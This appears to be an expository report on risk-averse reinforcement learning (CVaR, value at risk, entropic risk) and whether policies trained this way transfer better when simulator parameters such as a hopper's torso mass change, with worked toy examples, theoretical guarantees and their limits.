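# Do risk-averse reinforcement-learning policies transfer better when simulator parameters change?

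## Risk-averse policies and changed simulators: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. It needs many trials, and a robot that is still learning falls over and breaks things, so engineers often train the program in a simulation before using it on the real task. The simulation never matches that task exactly. Risk-averse reinforcement learning trains a program to do well in its worst outcomes instead of on average. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) described it as a popular way to make a program robust to changes in its environment. Whether it works depends on what varies during training, what changes afterwards and how researchers measure success.

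### A hopper with the wrong mass

A common test case is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward as fast as it can. The version in *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) has four body parts and three joints. The *policy* is the rule that sets three joint torques at every time step, based on 12 numbers that describe the robot's posture and motion. Here it is a small neural network. Each step earns a reward equal to the forward speed, plus a bonus of 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The *return* $R$ is the total reward collected in an episode. Standard training is *risk-neutral*, meaning that its goal is the policy with the highest average return, $\mathbb{E}[R]$.

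The *simulator parameters* are numbers that the policy does not control, such as the mass of the torso, the friction of the ground, and the damping and inertia of the joints. The *nominal simulator* uses their default values. A *parameter shift* is a difference between the parameter values in training and at test time. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained risk-neutral policies for the hopper at a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 and tested them at other masses. Even a slightly different mass made the hopper fall over when moving forward.

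### Value at risk, CVaR and entropic risk

A risk-averse method replaces the average return with a number that gives low returns more weight. The simplest candidate is *value at risk* (VaR), a quantile. If $F(z)$ is the probability that the return is at most $z$, then for a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

VaR marks where the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes ends, and is silent on how bad the outcomes below that mark are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages over them:

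$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(R)\,d\gamma.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more risk aversion. Some papers use the opposite convention. For example, *RASR* (2022) uses a level of 0.8 for the worst 20% of outcomes, which is $\alpha = 0.2$ here.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The safe route always returns 8. The risky route returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, when something blocks the road. Its average is 9, so risk-neutral training picks it. For CVaR at level 0.2, take the worst 20% of outcomes on the risky route. Half of that share consists of blocked trips and half of ordinary ones:

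$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2} = \frac{0.1 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10}{0.2} = 5.$$

The safe route has a CVaR of 8 at every level. For $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, the risky route's CVaR is $10 - 1/\alpha$. This is 5 at $\alpha = 0.2$, so training for CVaR at that level picks the safe route. The risky route's CVaR rises above 8 when $\alpha$ is greater than 0.5, so a mildly risk-averse policy with $\alpha = 0.7$ would still take the risky route. Training for VaR at level 0.2 would also pick the risky route, because its 20% quantile is 10.

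Many papers describe CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) points out that this shortcut holds when returns have a continuous distribution. On the risky route it would give 9, because no return there exceeds the VaR of 10. The correct value is 5. We also get 5 if we multiply the probability of a blockage by $1/\alpha = 5$, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5, and take the ordinary average. This change in probabilities is the source of the link between CVaR and worst-case dynamics.

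*Entropic risk* weights outcomes exponentially. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, define it as

$$\mathrm{EntRM}_\beta(R) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

with a negative $\beta$ for risk aversion and the plain average at $\beta = 0$. The risky route scores 8.41 at $\beta = -0.1$, still above the safe route's 8, and 7.53 at $\beta = -0.2$. The attraction is computational. Entropic risk satisfies a step-by-step equation like the one that standard reinforcement learning relies on, whereas the best policy for CVaR usually has to keep track of the reward collected so far. The drawback is that $\beta$ has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. If the designer counts the same rewards in units a tenth of the size, the safe route returns 80 and the risky one 100 or 0. The risky route's score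 at $\beta = -0.1$ is then only 23, and the choice flips. CVaR merely grows tenfold. Two papers that use the same $\beta$ on tasks with different rewards may therefore have trained for very different degrees of caution.

### Chance variation and parameter uncertainty

The route example leaves open why the road is sometimes blocked, which is the main point for transfer. Rigter and colleagues illustrate two kinds of uncertainty with an automated taxi service. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings make every trip a little different, even for a driver who knows the city perfectly. This is *chance variation*, or aleatoric uncertainty. The taxis also start each new day without knowing the traffic conditions, but they can learn them. This is *parameter uncertainty*, a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with data.

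In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) use "epistemic" only for errors that more training data would remove. They treat uncertainty about the deployment environment as something that training data cannot remove. For example, more episodes in a simulator with a torso mass of 6 do not reveal the mass of the robot that the policy will later control.

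The risky route can take two forms. In the first, any given road has a one-in-ten chance of being blocked in each episode. In the second, one road in ten is permanently closed, the rest are always open, and the nominal simulator contains an open road. The table gives the value of the risky route under four objectives, with CVaR at level 0.2. The safe route is worth 8 in every case.

| Cause of the blockage | Average over everything | CVaR of returns in the nominal simulator | CVaR of each road's average return | CVaR of returns over all roads and episodes |
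|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, in one episode out of ten | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| One road in ten always closed | 9 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A method that measures risk within the nominal simulator avoids the chance blockages but not the closed road, because the risky route never fails in the nominal simulator in that case. A method that averages the return on each road and then focuses on the worst roads avoids the closed road but not the chance blockages. Only the objective in the last column leads to the safe route in both cases.

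All four objectives occur in the literature. Domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a policy for unknown parameters, trains on many randomly drawn parameter values and maximises the average return over them, so it is neutral to both kinds of uncertainty. According to Rigter and colleagues, the earlier CVaR methods they reviewed assume access to the true environment and optimise CVaR in it, as in the table's nominal-simulator column. Their own method optimises CVaR over the whole spread of returns, including variation from both unknown parameters and chance.

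Aversion to parameter uncertainty alone is the aim of *robust* methods, which maximise the average return under the worst parameter values in a given set. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that such methods are neutral towards chance, and that this suits a policy that will run many times, since lucky and unlucky runs average out. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, place these methods in a wider family with the objective

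$$\max_\pi\ \rho\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi, P]\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the unknown dynamics, and $\rho$ a risk measure such as CVaR that acts on $P$ only. The inner average removes chance variation before the risk measure applies.

EPOpt's stated objective is to maximise the average return over the worst share of parameter values, but its training procedure selects the worst episodes instead. Rajeswaran and colleagues drew 240 sets of parameter values in each round of training, ran one episode with each, and in their main experiments updated the policy on the worst tenth of those episodes. An episode can land in that tenth because the torso was heavy or because the start was unlucky, so the procedure is averse to a mixture of bad parameter values and bad luck.

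How long a parameter keeps its value also matters. A torso has one mass for the whole episode, and Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build this into their definition of the problem. Some methods instead redraw the dynamics at every step, so good and bad draws partly cancel. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process earns 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability $X$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If each later reward counts 0.9 times the one before, the average return is about 2.56 when $X$ is drawn once and 1.82 when it is redrawn at every step. When $X$ is drawn once, the expected return can be anything from 1 to 10 depending on its value. Risk aversion towards redrawn dynamics therefore differs from preparing for a robot that stays heavy for a whole episode.

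### Three ways to set up the training

Studies of risk aversion and transfer use three arrangements. In the simplest, the policy trains in a single fixed simulator with one torso mass, and its returns vary only because of random starting positions, random events, or randomness in its own actions. Any protection against a different mass is then a side effect. If neither the simulator nor the policy is random, every risk measure described above equals the plain return, so risk-averse training is no different from ordinary training.

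Another approach is to train the policy across a range of parameter values. For the hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew the torso mass from a bell curve centred on 6 and cut off at 3 and 9, and varied friction, damping and inertia in the same way. The designer has to know which parameters may change and roughly by how much. Because this training exposes even a risk-neutral policy to parameter variation, the natural risk-neutral comparison is domain randomisation over the same range.

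The remaining arrangement works with a learned or artificially perturbed model. Rigter considers the case in which only a fixed set of recorded data exists. A program first learns a model of the dynamics from the data and then trains the policy inside that model. Plain training tends to exploit regions where the data are thin and the model is wrong, and risk aversion is one way to keep the policy out of them. Queeney and Benosman start from one training environment and distort what happens in it. Whenever the state moves from $s$ to $s'$, they compute alternative next states

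$$\tilde{s}' = s + (s' - s)(1 + x),$$

with $x$ drawn at random for each coordinate, in their experiments between −0.2 and 0.2. Each recorded movement thus becomes up to 20% larger or smaller, and the risk measure gives the less favourable versions more weight. This requires no knowledge of which physical parameter will change, but nothing ensures that the distortions resemble a heavier torso.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and noise

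*Interpolation* means testing on parameter values inside the range used in training, and *extrapolation* means testing outside it. Packer and colleagues built their benchmark on this distinction. Their hopper has a default torso density of 1,000. The "random" version draws the density from 750 to 1,250, and the "extreme" version draws it from 500 to 750 or from 1,250 to 1,500. Training and testing on the random version measures interpolation. A policy trained only at the default density extrapolates whenever the density changes. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) makes a similar distinction between dynamics inside and outside the training distribution. The boundary is less clear with several parameters. Kirk and colleagues point out that a test can combine values that each appeared in training, such as a heavy torso and a slippery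 floor, but never together.

Transfer here means how well a trained policy performs, measured by its return, in the changed environment without further training. Kirk and colleagues call this zero-shot policy transfer. Their definition lets a policy with memory adjust its behaviour within an episode but not learn from one test episode to the next. EPOpt also includes an optional step that uses data from the target environment to correct the range of simulators, so results with that step do not measure zero-shot transfer.

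A parameter shift also differs from noise. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, separates disturbances of what the policy observes, of the actions it sends, and of the environment itself. Random errors in a sensor reading change from step to step and partly cancel, whereas a torso that is 0.5 long instead of 0.3, one of the benchmark's examples, affects every step in the same way. Good performance under noisy actions is therefore weak evidence that a policy will perform well when a mass changes. A constant delay between command and movement is a borderline case, but this report counts it as a parameter shift because it lasts for the whole episode. The report also counts a change in the *rate* of random events, even though each event is a matter of chance.

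### Better than what, on which measure, under which shift?

The two routes show why the question needs all three parts. Suppose risk-averse training has settled on the safe route and risk-neutral training on the risky one. If the blockage rate at test time is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the risky route averages 7 and the risk-averse policy transfers better. At a rate of 0.15, the risky route averages 8.5, which is better than the safe route, but its CVaR at level 0.2 drops to 2.5, which is much worse. If the test environment changes the safe route instead, say through roadworks that cut its return to 4, the risk-averse policy is worse on both measures. Risk aversion helps when the shift worsens the outcomes that the policy learned to avoid, but the definition of CVaR doesn't ensure that the shift will do so.

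A simulated four-legged robot shows the same dependence. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trained policies at five CVaR levels, plus a risk-neutral policy with the standard algorithm PPO, and tested all six in eight changed environments. Lower levels of $\alpha$ gave better results in four of the environments, including those with delayed joint commands and rough ground. A moderate level of 0.25 did best under changed friction, and the risk-neutral policy did best on inclines.

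The choice of comparison policy matters as much. The baselines in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tests a hopper under changed mass, friction and gravity, include domain randomisation, a version of PPO with a CVaR constraint, and a method that trains against the worst dynamics in a set. These methods differ in more than how they treat risk, since some of them train on many parameter values. To isolate risk aversion, the comparison policy should use the same algorithm, simulators and amount of training, and differ only in having $\alpha$ set to 1 or $\beta$ set to 0.

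Researchers measure performance by the average return, a low percentile of return, CVaR or a success rate. CVaR at low levels is hard to estimate because it rests on few episodes. Packer and colleagues chose the share of episodes in which the hopper walks 20 metres, because a heavier torso changes the energy cost, and so the reward, without changing whether the robot covers the distance. The drop in return between training and test is a poor substitute for any of these measures because, as Kirk and colleagues observe, a policy acting at random would probably show no drop.

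More precisely, the question is whether a risk-averse policy, without further training, scores higher on a stated measure in the changed environment than a risk-neutral policy trained in otherwise the same way, and for which parameter shifts this holds.

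## What theory guarantees when the dynamics change

In the delivery example, the risky route's CVaR at level 0.2 equals the average return the route would have if the probability of a blockage rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Every CVaR is likewise the average return under some less favourable probabilities. Most claims that risk-averse training prepares a policy for changed dynamics rest on this fact. It gives a guarantee, but one that doesn't cover many parameter shifts.

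### CVaR as a worst-case average

Take a fixed policy with possible returns $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_m$ and training probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. Now replace these with new probabilities $q_i$, under the rule that no probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. The lowest average that the rule allows is the CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i r_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_i q_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

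The worst $q$ gives the lowest return as much probability as the rule permits, $p_1/\alpha$, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The last outcome to receive any probability usually gets only part of its permitted share, and all better outcomes get nothing. No other choice gives a lower average, because it would put probability on a higher return while a lower one could still take more. This $q$ covers exactly the worst share $\alpha$ of the original distribution, with the probabilities divided by $\alpha$, so its average return is the CVaR. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states this result, called the *dual form*, together with its counterparts for other risk measures.

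The dual form puts a floor under the average return at test time. If a change in the environment multiplies no outcome's probability by more than $1/\alpha$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R),$$

where the right-hand side comes from training alone. Training for CVaR looks for the policy with the highest floor, which need not be the policy with the highest return in the environment that it later meets. At level 0.2 the floor is 5 for the risky route and 8 for the safe one.

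| Test environment | Average on the risky route | Average on the safe route | Within the factor of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage rate 0.1, as in training | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Blockage rate 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Blockage rate 0.5 | 5 | 8 | Yes, at the limit |
| Blockage rate 0.8 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Blockage rate 0.1, roadworks on the safe route | 9 | 4 | No |

The safe route has the better average once the blockage rate exceeds 0.2. At a rate of 0.8, the risky route's average drops below its floor of 5, because blockages are eight times as likely as in training and the guarantee covers only a fivefold increase. The safe route still has the better average there. With the roadworks, the safe route returns 4, which is below its floor of 8, and the risk-averse choice has the worse average. The guarantee doesn't cover this change because the safe route returned 8 in every training episode, so a return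 of 4 had probability zero, and a fivefold increase leaves it at zero.

### Entropic risk and the Kullback-Leibler penalty

Entropic risk has a dual form too, with a penalty in place of the hard limit. For a negative $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{EntRM}_\beta(R) = \min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[R] + \frac{1}{|\beta|}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \Big\}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

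The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* KL measures how far the new probabilities lie from the old ones. It is zero when they agree and infinite when $q$ gives probability to an outcome that $p$ rules out. The minimum lies at $q^*$, which multiplies each $p_i$ by $e^{\beta r_i}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Substituting $q^*$ into the divergence gives, for any $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] + \frac{1}{|\beta|}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{EntRM}_\beta(R) + \frac{1}{|\beta|}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*),$$

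and the last term is never negative. On the risky route with $\beta = -0.2$, the worst case has a blockage probability of 0.45. The average return is then 5.49 and the penalty 2.04, which add up to the 7.53 found earlier.

Moving the penalty to the other side gives a floor that sinks gradually as the shift grows:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] \ge \mathrm{EntRM}_\beta(R) - \frac{1}{|\beta|}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

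A rise in the blockage rate from 0.1 to 0.3 has a divergence of 0.154, so the floor is 6.76, close to the true average of 7. Grand-Clément also gives a version with a hard limit, *entropic value at risk*, which is the lowest average over all $q$ whose divergence is at most $-\log\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the blockage rate can rise to 0.86, compared with 0.5 for CVaR, so the same level gives different amounts of protection under the two measures.

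A method can combine the two dual forms. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the dual form of CVaR to justify generating bad trajectories for the policy to train on. Its generator cannot directly select the worst share $\alpha$ of trajectories, so it weights them in proportion to $e^{-cR}$ for a positive constant $c$. This is the entropic reweighting with $\beta = -c$, which the method then tunes to respect CVaR's limit of $1/\alpha$.

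### From outcomes to transition probabilities

A mass or a friction coefficient changes the dynamics, and the returns change as a consequence. The standard model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which depend only on the current state and action. Robust methods replace the single $P$ with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of candidates, which gives a *robust* Markov decision process:

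$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi, P].$$

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connected CVaR to this problem. They multiply the transition probabilities at each step $t$ by factors $\delta_t$, chosen so that the results are still probabilities. They also limit the product of the factors along every possible trajectory:

$$\delta_1(s_1 \mid s_0)\,\delta_2(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots\delta_T(s_T \mid s_{T-1}) \le \eta.$$

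Their theorem states that the worst average under all such perturbations equals the CVaR at level $\alpha = 1/\eta$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the perturbation multiplies it by the product of the factors. The proof uses that product as $q_i/p_i$ in the dual form, with $\eta$ as $1/\alpha$.

The equality also requires that every permitted reweighting of whole trajectories correspond to some set of perturbed transitions. Grand-Clément shows that it does if the transitions may depend on the entire history. The factors in Chow and colleagues' formula depend only on the current and next states, which is not enough in general. Suppose a robot makes three deliveries, each of which fails with probability one half. The worst half of episodes are those with at least two failures. CVaR at level 0.5 doubles their probability and gives the others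 zero probability. Under this reweighting, the third delivery is certain to fail after one failure and one success, but fails only half the time after two failures. Its failure probability therefore depends on the number of earlier failures, and making the robot's torso heavier would not create that dependence.

Grand-Clément adds that when a policy chooses actions at random, the reweighting changes the action probabilities as well as the transition probabilities. Part of the protection is then against bad luck in the policy's own choices, which are not part of the environment.

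### One budget for the whole episode

The limit $\eta$ applies to an entire trajectory. Chow and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it prevents the worst from happening at every step and so avoids excessive caution. But a parameter shift acts at every step. Suppose it multiplies the probability of some transition by the same factor at each of the hopper's 1,000 steps. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the shift stays within the limit only if that factor is at most $10^{1/1000}$, or about 1.0023, which is an increase of 0.23% per step.

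The delivery robot example shows the effect on a smaller scale. An episode now consists of several trips on the risky route, each with its own one-in-ten chance of a blockage, and we compute the CVaR of the total return at level 0.2. The last column gives the lasting blockage rate at which the average return would fall to that CVaR.

| Trips per episode | Average return in training | CVaR at level 0.2 | Equivalent lasting blockage rate |
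|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90 | 75.8 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 900 | 856 | 0.14 |

Good and bad luck partly cancel over many trips, so the worst fifth of long episodes is not much worse than the average episode. With 100 trips, the safe route returns 800 and the risky route has a CVaR of 856, so training at level 0.2 no longer leads to the safe route. If the blockage rate then rose permanently to 0.3, the risky route would average 700. The same $\alpha$ thus protects less against a lasting change when an episode contains more independent chance events. This loss of protection disappears if the road is randomly open or blocked for the whole episode, because good luck on one trip can then no longer offset bad luck on another.

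### Static and step-by-step risk measures

A *static* risk measure applies once, to the total return of an episode. A *step-by-step* measure, also called nested or dynamic, applies at every step to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of everything after it:

$$\rho\big(r_1 + \rho(r_2 + \rho(r_3 + \cdots))\big).$$

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that step-by-step CVaR corresponds to a robust Markov decision process in which each transition probability may grow by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$ at every step, regardless of what happened before. Uncertainty sets like this one, where the worst-case probabilities can be set separately for each state and action, are called *rectangular*. An algorithm can solve rectangular problems one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the episode, whereas robust problems without this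 structure are computationally hard in general.

On ten risky trips at level 0.2, step-by-step CVaR is 50, the average return when the blockage rate is 0.5 on every trip. Static CVaR is 75.8. The step-by-step measure therefore suits a lasting change better, but it is more pessimistic. Over $T$ steps, it can multiply the probability of a trajectory by up to $(1/\alpha)^T$. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prefer the static measure for this reason in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. They also argue that a step-by-step value is hard to interpret because it need not describe the worst share of any distribution of returns.

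The value of the step-by-step measure can also depend on when information arrives. Suppose a blockage on a single risky trip happens in two stages. A lorry appears with probability 0.2, and if it appears, it stops across the road with probability 0.5. The chance of a blockage is still 0.1 and static CVaR is still 5. But the step-by-step measure at level 0.2 can raise both probabilities to 1, which makes the blockage certain and the value 0. The length of a simulator's time step can therefore affect how cautious the policy becomes.

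Static CVaR can also be inconsistent over time, because a plan that maximises it at the start may no longer be best halfway through, when the robot applies the same measure to what remains. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2025) call such a plan a precommitment strategy, which works only if the robot sticks to it. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites an earlier proof that the only measures free of this problem are those that repeat a static measure at each step.

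Entropic risk avoids both difficulties. It gives the same value whether it is applied at every step or once to the total, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only other risk measures with this property are the average and the worst case, which are the two limits of entropic risk. Osogami proved that maximising expected exponential utility, which amounts to maximising entropic risk, is equivalent to a robust problem with a Kullback-Leibler penalty at each step. (Osogami's formula multiplies the penalty by the risk parameter, but the paper's own definition of entropic risk implies dividing by it, as in the formula above.) The penalties add up over an episode, so a lasting rise in the blockage rate from 0.1 to 0.3 has a divergence of 0.154 on one trip and 1.54 on ten.

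### A popular algorithm that can miss the best policy

Each floor so far applies to a fixed policy. Finding the policy with the highest floor is a separate problem. For static CVaR, a widely used algorithm by Chow and colleagues adds the current risk level to the state and adjusts it after each transition, according to how much the worst-case reweighting raises or lowers that transition's probability. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this algorithm can return a suboptimal policy, however finely it divides the range of risk levels.

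Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and $\alpha = 0.5$. In the first state, the policy can stop for a return of 0 or gamble, which returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state it always receives 10. If it stops, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, and so is the CVaR. If it gambles, the worst half contains all the losses and some of the tens:

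$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14.$$

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4. It picks the best action separately for each reweighting of the two starting states, then takes the worst reweighting. Stopping yields more than 4 if the first state's weight is below 0.6, and gambling does if it is above 0.6. But a real policy has to commit to one action in the first state, and its CVaR is its value under the worst reweighting for that action. The algorithm swaps the maximum over actions with the minimum over reweightings, which changes the result.

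*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that the value computed by this method is never below the policy's true CVaR and can be above it. Overestimation is the dangerous error for robustness, because a user would rely on a lower bound that doesn't hold. Godbout and Durand also ruled out an attractive feature of the approach, a single policy that is optimal for every initial risk level. In their example, the best policies for initial levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same adjusted level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

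The finding doesn't affect the dual form or the link between CVaR and perturbed transitions. Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition still evaluates a fixed policy correctly, as long as the policy's actions don't depend on the adjusted risk level. Algorithms that add the reward collected so far to the state are also unaffected. Muni and colleagues developed a version of this approach that gives the learner useful feedback at every step, rather than only at the end as in the classical version, and proved that it converges. Hau and colleagues list the 2021 method of Rigter and colleagues for unknown dynamics among the papers that depend on the faulty step.

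Muni and colleagues note that most deep reinforcement-learning methods that optimize a policy directly for CVaR consider only policies that react to the current state and ignore the reward collected so far. Such a policy still has a valid floor, equal to its own CVaR, though it may not be the highest available.

### Changes that reweighting cannot reach

The most serious limit is that the guarantees don't cover outcomes that never occur in training. Godbout and Durand point out that the perturbations behind CVaR multiply probabilities, so they affect only events that already have some chance of happening. Entropic risk has the same restriction because its penalty becomes infinite for new events. If the nominal simulator contains only an open road and the robot later meets a closed one, the risky route's CVaR floor is 10 at every $\alpha$, but its actual return is 0.

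Parameter shifts in physics simulators are usually of this kind. With a torso mass of 6, a given posture and given torques lead the hopper to exactly one next posture, and with a mass of 7 they lead to a different one. The new trajectory had probability zero in training, so reweighting by a factor of $1/\alpha$ can't produce it, however large the factor is. Random starting positions and random actions don't help, because the new combination of posture, torques and next posture is still impossible under the old mass. If nothing is random, the choice of $\alpha$ has no effect.

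The floor holds whenever the *returns* under the new mass are a permitted reweighting of the returns under the old one, even if the trajectories don't match. A slightly heavier hopper could meet this condition if it only has its usual bad episodes more often, but not if it falls over at once, which it never did in training. The theory cannot distinguish these cases without a test at the new mass.

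Risk aversion can still help outside the guarantee. Chow and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. They computed a risk-averse policy at $\alpha = 0.11$ and a risk-neutral policy, both on the original map. They then shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half and ran each policy 400 times on 20 altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse policy 5 times. On successful runs, the risk-averse policy's average cost was only 4% higher than the risk-neutral policy's.

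An obstacle in a formerly free cell causes collisions that were impossible in training, so the theorem does not explain this result. Random moves in training made it risky to pass close to an obstacle, so the policy probably learned to keep a safety margin, which also protected it when an obstacle was one cell out of place. The benefit depended on the training noise resembling the change at test time. The experiment also used the algorithm that Hau and colleagues later showed to be unreliable, so the policy may not have been the best one for its risk level.

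Adding noise to the simulator extends the theory itself. Suppose the designer adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every next state, and a changed mass displaces each next state by a distance $d$. Every next state is now possible, and the divergence between the old and new dynamics is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per step. The entropic floor over $T$ steps becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] \ge \mathrm{EntRM}_\beta(R) - \frac{T\,d^2}{2\,|\beta|\,\sigma^2}.$$

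A displacement of a tenth of $\sigma$ at each step adds up to a divergence of 5 over 1,000 steps. Halving the noise quadruples the divergence for the same displacement, so the guarantee is weakest in the simulators with the least noise. CVaR benefits less from noise, because the ratio between the densities of two displaced bell curves has no upper limit and eventually exceeds any $1/\alpha$.

Training on many parameter values makes the relevant outcomes possible more directly. If the simulator draws a new torso mass for each episode, the CVaR over all episodes is a lower bound on the average return over any group of masses that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the draws, but not on the return for each single mass. With one road in ten permanently closed, a CVaR level of 0.2 covers a closure probability of up to 0.5. The guarantee extends to a robot that certainly faces the closed road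 only if the level is 0.1 or below. Queeney and Benosman prove a related equivalence for risk measures over a distribution of transition models.

Another remedy is to let the worst case change outcomes as well as their probabilities. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) develops a general theory of robust risk measures, which take the worst value of a risk measure over a set of distributions. Coache and Jaimungal use such a measure at every step. Their set contains all distributions within a *Wasserstein distance* $\varepsilon$ of the original. This distance measures how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If roadworks cut the safe route's return from 8 to 4, the new distribution is at a distance of 4 from the original, so the set includes it when $\varepsilon$ is at least 4.

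But including them does not change the decision. The worst CVaR within distance $\varepsilon$ is the original CVaR minus $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$. This deduction is the same for both routes, so the safe route is still better by 3 at level 0.2. To reverse the choice, the designer would have to allow larger movements on the safe route than on the risky one, which requires knowing in advance which route might change. Coache and Jaimungal also use a narrower set that keeps the mean and variance of the outcomes fixed, and they consider such constraints essential for decision problems. That set excludes the roadworks because they change the mean.

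## Experiments that train in one fixed simulator

The guarantees for CVaR and entropic risk do not cover a hopper whose torso is heavier than in training. Risk-averse training could still help such a hopper, as it helped the simulated vehicle when the obstacles moved, but researchers can find out only by experiment. The simplest experiment is to train a risk-averse policy and a risk-neutral policy in the nominal simulator, then run both at other values of a parameter such as torso mass. If the risk-averse policy does better, the cause may be its caution or some other difference between the two training methods.

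### Where the spread in returns comes from

A risk measure can respond only to differences between training episodes. Most of these experiments use tasks from MuJoCo, a deterministic physics simulator, meaning one with no randomness of its own. The differences therefore come only from the starting posture and the random part of the policy's actions, which the policy needs in order to learn. The starting postures vary very little, so nearly all the differences come from this *exploration noise*.

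Some researchers who study risk aversion for its own sake add randomness to these tasks. Rigter pushed the hopper and a two-legged walker with a random horizontal force that drifts like wind, up to 5 newtons for the hopper and 12 for the walker. The experiments in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) add noise to the reward in one region of the track, so a policy trained for CVaR should run in the other direction. That is a sensible test of risk aversion, but learning to avoid a noisy reward does not prepare a robot for a heavier body.

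Exploration noise can produce useful caution. Suppose a robot walking beside a ledge aims to stay a distance $m$ from the edge. Exploration noise shifts its path once per episode by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot gets a return of 0 if it falls and $10 - m$ otherwise, because a wider detour takes longer. The table gives the best $m$ under each objective. It also gives the share of test episodes that end in a fall when exploration noise stays on and a changed parameter pushes the robot 0.5 towards the edge in every episode.

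| Exploration noise $\sigma$ | Training objective | Best margin | Falls in training | Falls after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average return | 1.6 | 5.6% | 14% |
| 1 | CVaR at level 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | Average return | 0.27 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 0.1 | CVaR at level 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.03% | 94% |

Training for CVaR gives a much wider margin when there is a lot of noise, and this margin also protects the robot from the constant push. Both margins are too narrow when there is little noise, so the protection depends on the noise being at least comparable to the later shift.

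Many algorithms also let the policy adjust its noise. A policy can then raise its CVaR by acting less randomly, which removes the bad episodes without widening the margin. If the robot on the ledge could reduce $\sigma$ to zero, it would walk right at the edge under both objectives.

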